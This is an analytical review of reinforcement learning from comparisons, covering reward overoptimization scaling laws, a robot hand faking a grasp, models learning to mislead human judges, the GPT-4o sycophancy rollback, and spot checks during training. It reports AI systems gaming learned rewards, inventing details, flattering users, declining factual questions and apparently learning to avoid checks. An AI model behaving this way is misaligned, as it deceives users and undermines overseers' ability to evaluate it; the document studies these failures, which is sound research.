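The evidence from *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, is less convincing. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's in 16. *KARL* presents this as proof that the agent gained abilities the starting model lacked. But training could produce the same result just by making the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises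 its success rate to 40%, it has a 64% chance in two. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the starting model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained one.

### New combinations of old steps

The two views are easier to reconcile if a behaviour consists of several steps. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and the starting model gets each one right 3% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce the whole solution about once in 1.2 million attempts, so training is unlikely ever to reward it. But easier problems may need only one of the steps. If training on those raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will produce the whole solution 66% of the time. Training only made the model perform steps it was already capable of more often, but before training it almost never produced the complete solution.

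*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for this explanation with theory and experiments, and describes the resulting solutions as absent from the starting model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on skills and their combinations that a model which never produces a complete solution may still be able to learn one if it has the parts. As evidence of a limit, it cites a mathematics study in which training mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan, and weak planning held them back on less familiar problems.

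The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes a current consensus that training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. This also describes the Hopper, which started with random movements and reached a backflip through partial successes. A language model starts with many more behaviours to combine, so it can reach more new combinations, but it is harder to show that any of them is new.

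### Applying this to human comparisons

The acquisition experiments that state their reward used one that a program could check exactly. Such a reward allows long training, which matters because new behaviour can take a long time to appear, as it did in the letter puzzle. A reward learned from comparisons is accurate only for outputs similar to those that judges have seen, and a model that trains on it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes. Developers limit this with the KL penalty and by stopping early, but both also leave less time for new combinations to develop. When Yue and colleagues added even a small KL penalty to training with automatically checked answers, the success rate with one attempt hardly changed, but the model solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts.

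However, if a model fails a problem in every attempt, an answer checker returns zero each time and the model learns nothing. A human judge can still say which failure came closer, much as the contractors in Enduro favoured progress towards passing a car. Comparisons might therefore help a model reach combinations that a final-answer reward would never reinforce. None of the studies of summaries, web answers or the Playhouse tested this.

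Such a test would need people to judge what the starting model can do. Researchers could have it write a thousand answers to each question, ask people to pick the best one, and compare that with a single answer from the trained model. If people preferred the trained model's answer, selection from a thousand attempts could not explain its advantage. WebGPT is the closest to such a test. It used a reward network to choose the best of 64 answers from the starting model, and the chosen answer was a bigger improvement over a single attempt than the trained model's answer was.

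## New behaviours that nobody wanted

Some of the most surprising behaviours people have taught with comparisons were mistakes. In 2017, OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that in the video it only seemed to be holding the object.

### How the false grasp arose

A judge watching a flat video can see that the hand overlaps the object but can hardly tell how far apart they are. The hand appears to overlap the object anywhere on the line from the camera to the object, but touches it only at the far end. A hand that moves at random will sometimes cross this line. If the judge compares such a clip with one in which the hand is off to the side, the overlap looks closer to a grasp, so the judge picks it. The reward network then learns to score overlap highly, and the policy produces more of it.

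Later, the judge may see a real grasp next to a false one. If the two look the same, the judge will call a tie or choose at random, and the network will learn to score them equally. The policy then settles on whichever is easier. If the hand covers the object in 90% of attempts but grips it in only 5%, covering earns 18 times as much reward on average. More comparisons from the same camera would reinforce the mistake.

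OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. They could then see when a hovering hand was too near the camera and prefer clips in which it was level with the object, which lowers the learned reward for hovering. OpenAI reports that this solved the problem, but doesn't say how many more comparisons it took or how anyone noticed the behaviour. An experiment with a simulated judge would not have revealed it, because the camera angle doesn't affect a program that reads the hand's coordinates.

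### Mistaken judges and mistaken rewards

In the false grasp, the learned reward matched the judge's opinion, but the judge was wrong. In other cases, such as the Pong agent's endless volleys, the judge would have recognised the failure at once but was never shown it. Showing the judge the finished behaviour distinguishes these cases. If the judge approves, more comparisons of the same kind won't help, and the judge needs a better view or more knowledge. If the judge objects, the learned reward is wrong, and comparisons that include the behaviour should correct it.

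Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful training runs, stopped updating them with new feedback, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine Atari games, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the learned reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

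The likely reason is that a new agent takes a different route from the first and reaches situations that no comparison covered. The network scores some of these situations far too high, and an algorithm that maximises the score will tend to find them.

### Measuring how far a learned reward can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated judge and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then used a small model's scores either to pick the best of n answers or to train the policy by reinforcement learning. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

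Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best of n, the true score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls back to 0.75 at d = 3. These distances correspond to picking the best of about 6, 150 and 22,000 answers, so searching through 22,000 answers would do no better than searching through six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best of n from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

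Random error in the learned reward explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true score only 1 point above average. But with noise of this kind, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the learned score. The fall in the true score means that the learned reward has larger errors, or errors of a different kind, among the answers it rates most highly.

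Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many would be enough.

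In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The same curve appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

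### Two learned rewards and two bad habits

More recent work found a plateau where Gao and colleagues had found a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on rewards learned from simulated comparisons. They took the average of two larger reward models as the true score and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (rise in true score / rise in learned score)

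By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. The true score had levelled off, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In a run with a weaker penalty, the true score fell slightly after its peak.

They also asked the models about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and novels, and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

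| Model | Learned reward built on | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (before training) | 83 | 10 |
| Llama | (before training) | 95 | 21 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97 | 10 |
| Llama | Qwen | 100 | 10 |
| Qwen | Llama | 17 | 67 |
| Llama | Llama | 30 | 98 |

The reward built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident detail, so the models trained on it made things up. Models trained on the reward built on Llama typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it, because that reward favoured a show of diligence. Both rewards were trained on comparisons from the same pool, though on different numbers of them, and both predicted new comparisons with 79.8% accuracy. A developer who checked only this accuracy would not have known that the two rewards would produce nearly opposite habits.

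### Answers that mislead people

In all these experiments, a program supplied the true score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training in language models.)

In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. Judges in both tasks were paid more for correct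 verdicts.

The researchers trained models on three rewards. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Another imitated people's evaluations of arguments about such passages. The third, for programming, was a formula that checked whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had too few human judgments.

Training raised human judges' approval of the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved their correctness. The table shows how often the judges were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output. The second rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

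| Reward | Judges wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Evaluations of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simplest program tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The judges used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's, so they had not become careless. The starting model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and defended one answer throughout. Its programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that judges wrote. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's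 tests. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious flaws in the passage task. The program had cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

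The critics reran the version trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons, the only one of the three whose reward came from paired comparisons of outputs. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

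Chandna and colleagues conclude that the two flaws were entirely responsible for the reward exploitation, but another of their tests doesn't fit this. When they put both flaws back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the learned reward rose, so by their definition there was no exploitation. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the test also can't show whether people would have found the wrong answers more convincing.

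*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier posting of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate judges with no time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but according to the critics the original paper doesn't mention it. The posting also reports that the programming task cut off about a third of the problems. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

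The measured rise in human error is real for these models, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. In the passage task, the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answers without the passage, much as the judge of the robot hand couldn't see depth. When the missing information was supplied, training rewarded honest answers. The programming result has held up better, but its reward was a formula, so it doesn't show what human comparisons would have taught the model.

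### A flattering chatbot

A deployed system provides a less controlled example. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

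The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are not paired comparisons, since a user rates a single reply and is also the person it flatters. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

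Paired comparisons can have the same bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which human judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. However, comparisons don't always make a model more agreeable. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the models already tended to adopt a wrong answer that a user suggested, and training did not increase this tendency, because neither learned reward gave higher scores for doing so. A program made those comparisons, and it may not have the human bias towards agreement.

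### In what sense these behaviours were new

The trainers foresaw the backflip but not the false grasp. They wanted the hand to grasp the object, and the result did not match that goal. Nobody demonstrated the trick, and no benchmark rewarded it. It would be easy to code, though, because a formula could reward the hand for staying on the line between the camera and the object. The behaviour may also have occurred at the start of training, since a randomly moving hand will sometimes cross that line.

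The language models' failures are less new. Before training, the models that Wang and colleagues used already invented details in most of their answers about things that don't exist, and training mainly strengthened this tendency. Refusals to answer factual questions increased much more, from 21% to 98% in one case, but they also occurred before training. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but did not foresee that it would appear in this release.

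Being unforeseen doesn't make a behaviour a product of comparisons, because hand-written rewards cause such surprises too, as the one-legged Walker did.

### How much continued checking catches

Defenders of the method can reply that judges will catch these failures if they keep watching and can see clearly what the agent is doing, and the Atari experiments support this. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the comparisons had stopped. When comparisons continued, an agent that found a loophole soon showed it repeatedly in its clips, and the judge could mark them down. Scores still fell temporarily in some runs while the learned reward rose, especially when the judge made errors. However, the judge was usually simulated, so it recognised every loophole it saw.

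The remedy is less complete for language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an experiment with four rounds of training. In each round, a simulated judge compared the policy's newest answers, a new reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained again. Exploitation of the reward model shrank from round to round, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. But most of the methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method. Starting each round from the original policy was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early exploitation.

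Wang and colleagues tried spot checks during training. For a randomly chosen share of answers, the program replaced the learned reward with the true score and subtracted a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty worked better than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large, which was barely better than no checks. If the runs were as long as their main ones, with 512 answers in each of 600 steps, a 20% rate means about 61,000 accurate checks. A program can do that easily, but people would need about 10,000 hours at ten minutes per answer. When the checks instead targeted answers with suspicious scores, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which may be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks.

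Showing human judges more helps when somebody knows what they can't see, such as the depth of a scene or the text of a passage. But ChatGPT's users could already read every word of the flattering replies, and in small trials before the release they seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It has since promised to add tests for it, and to let doubts like these block a launch even when user trials look good.
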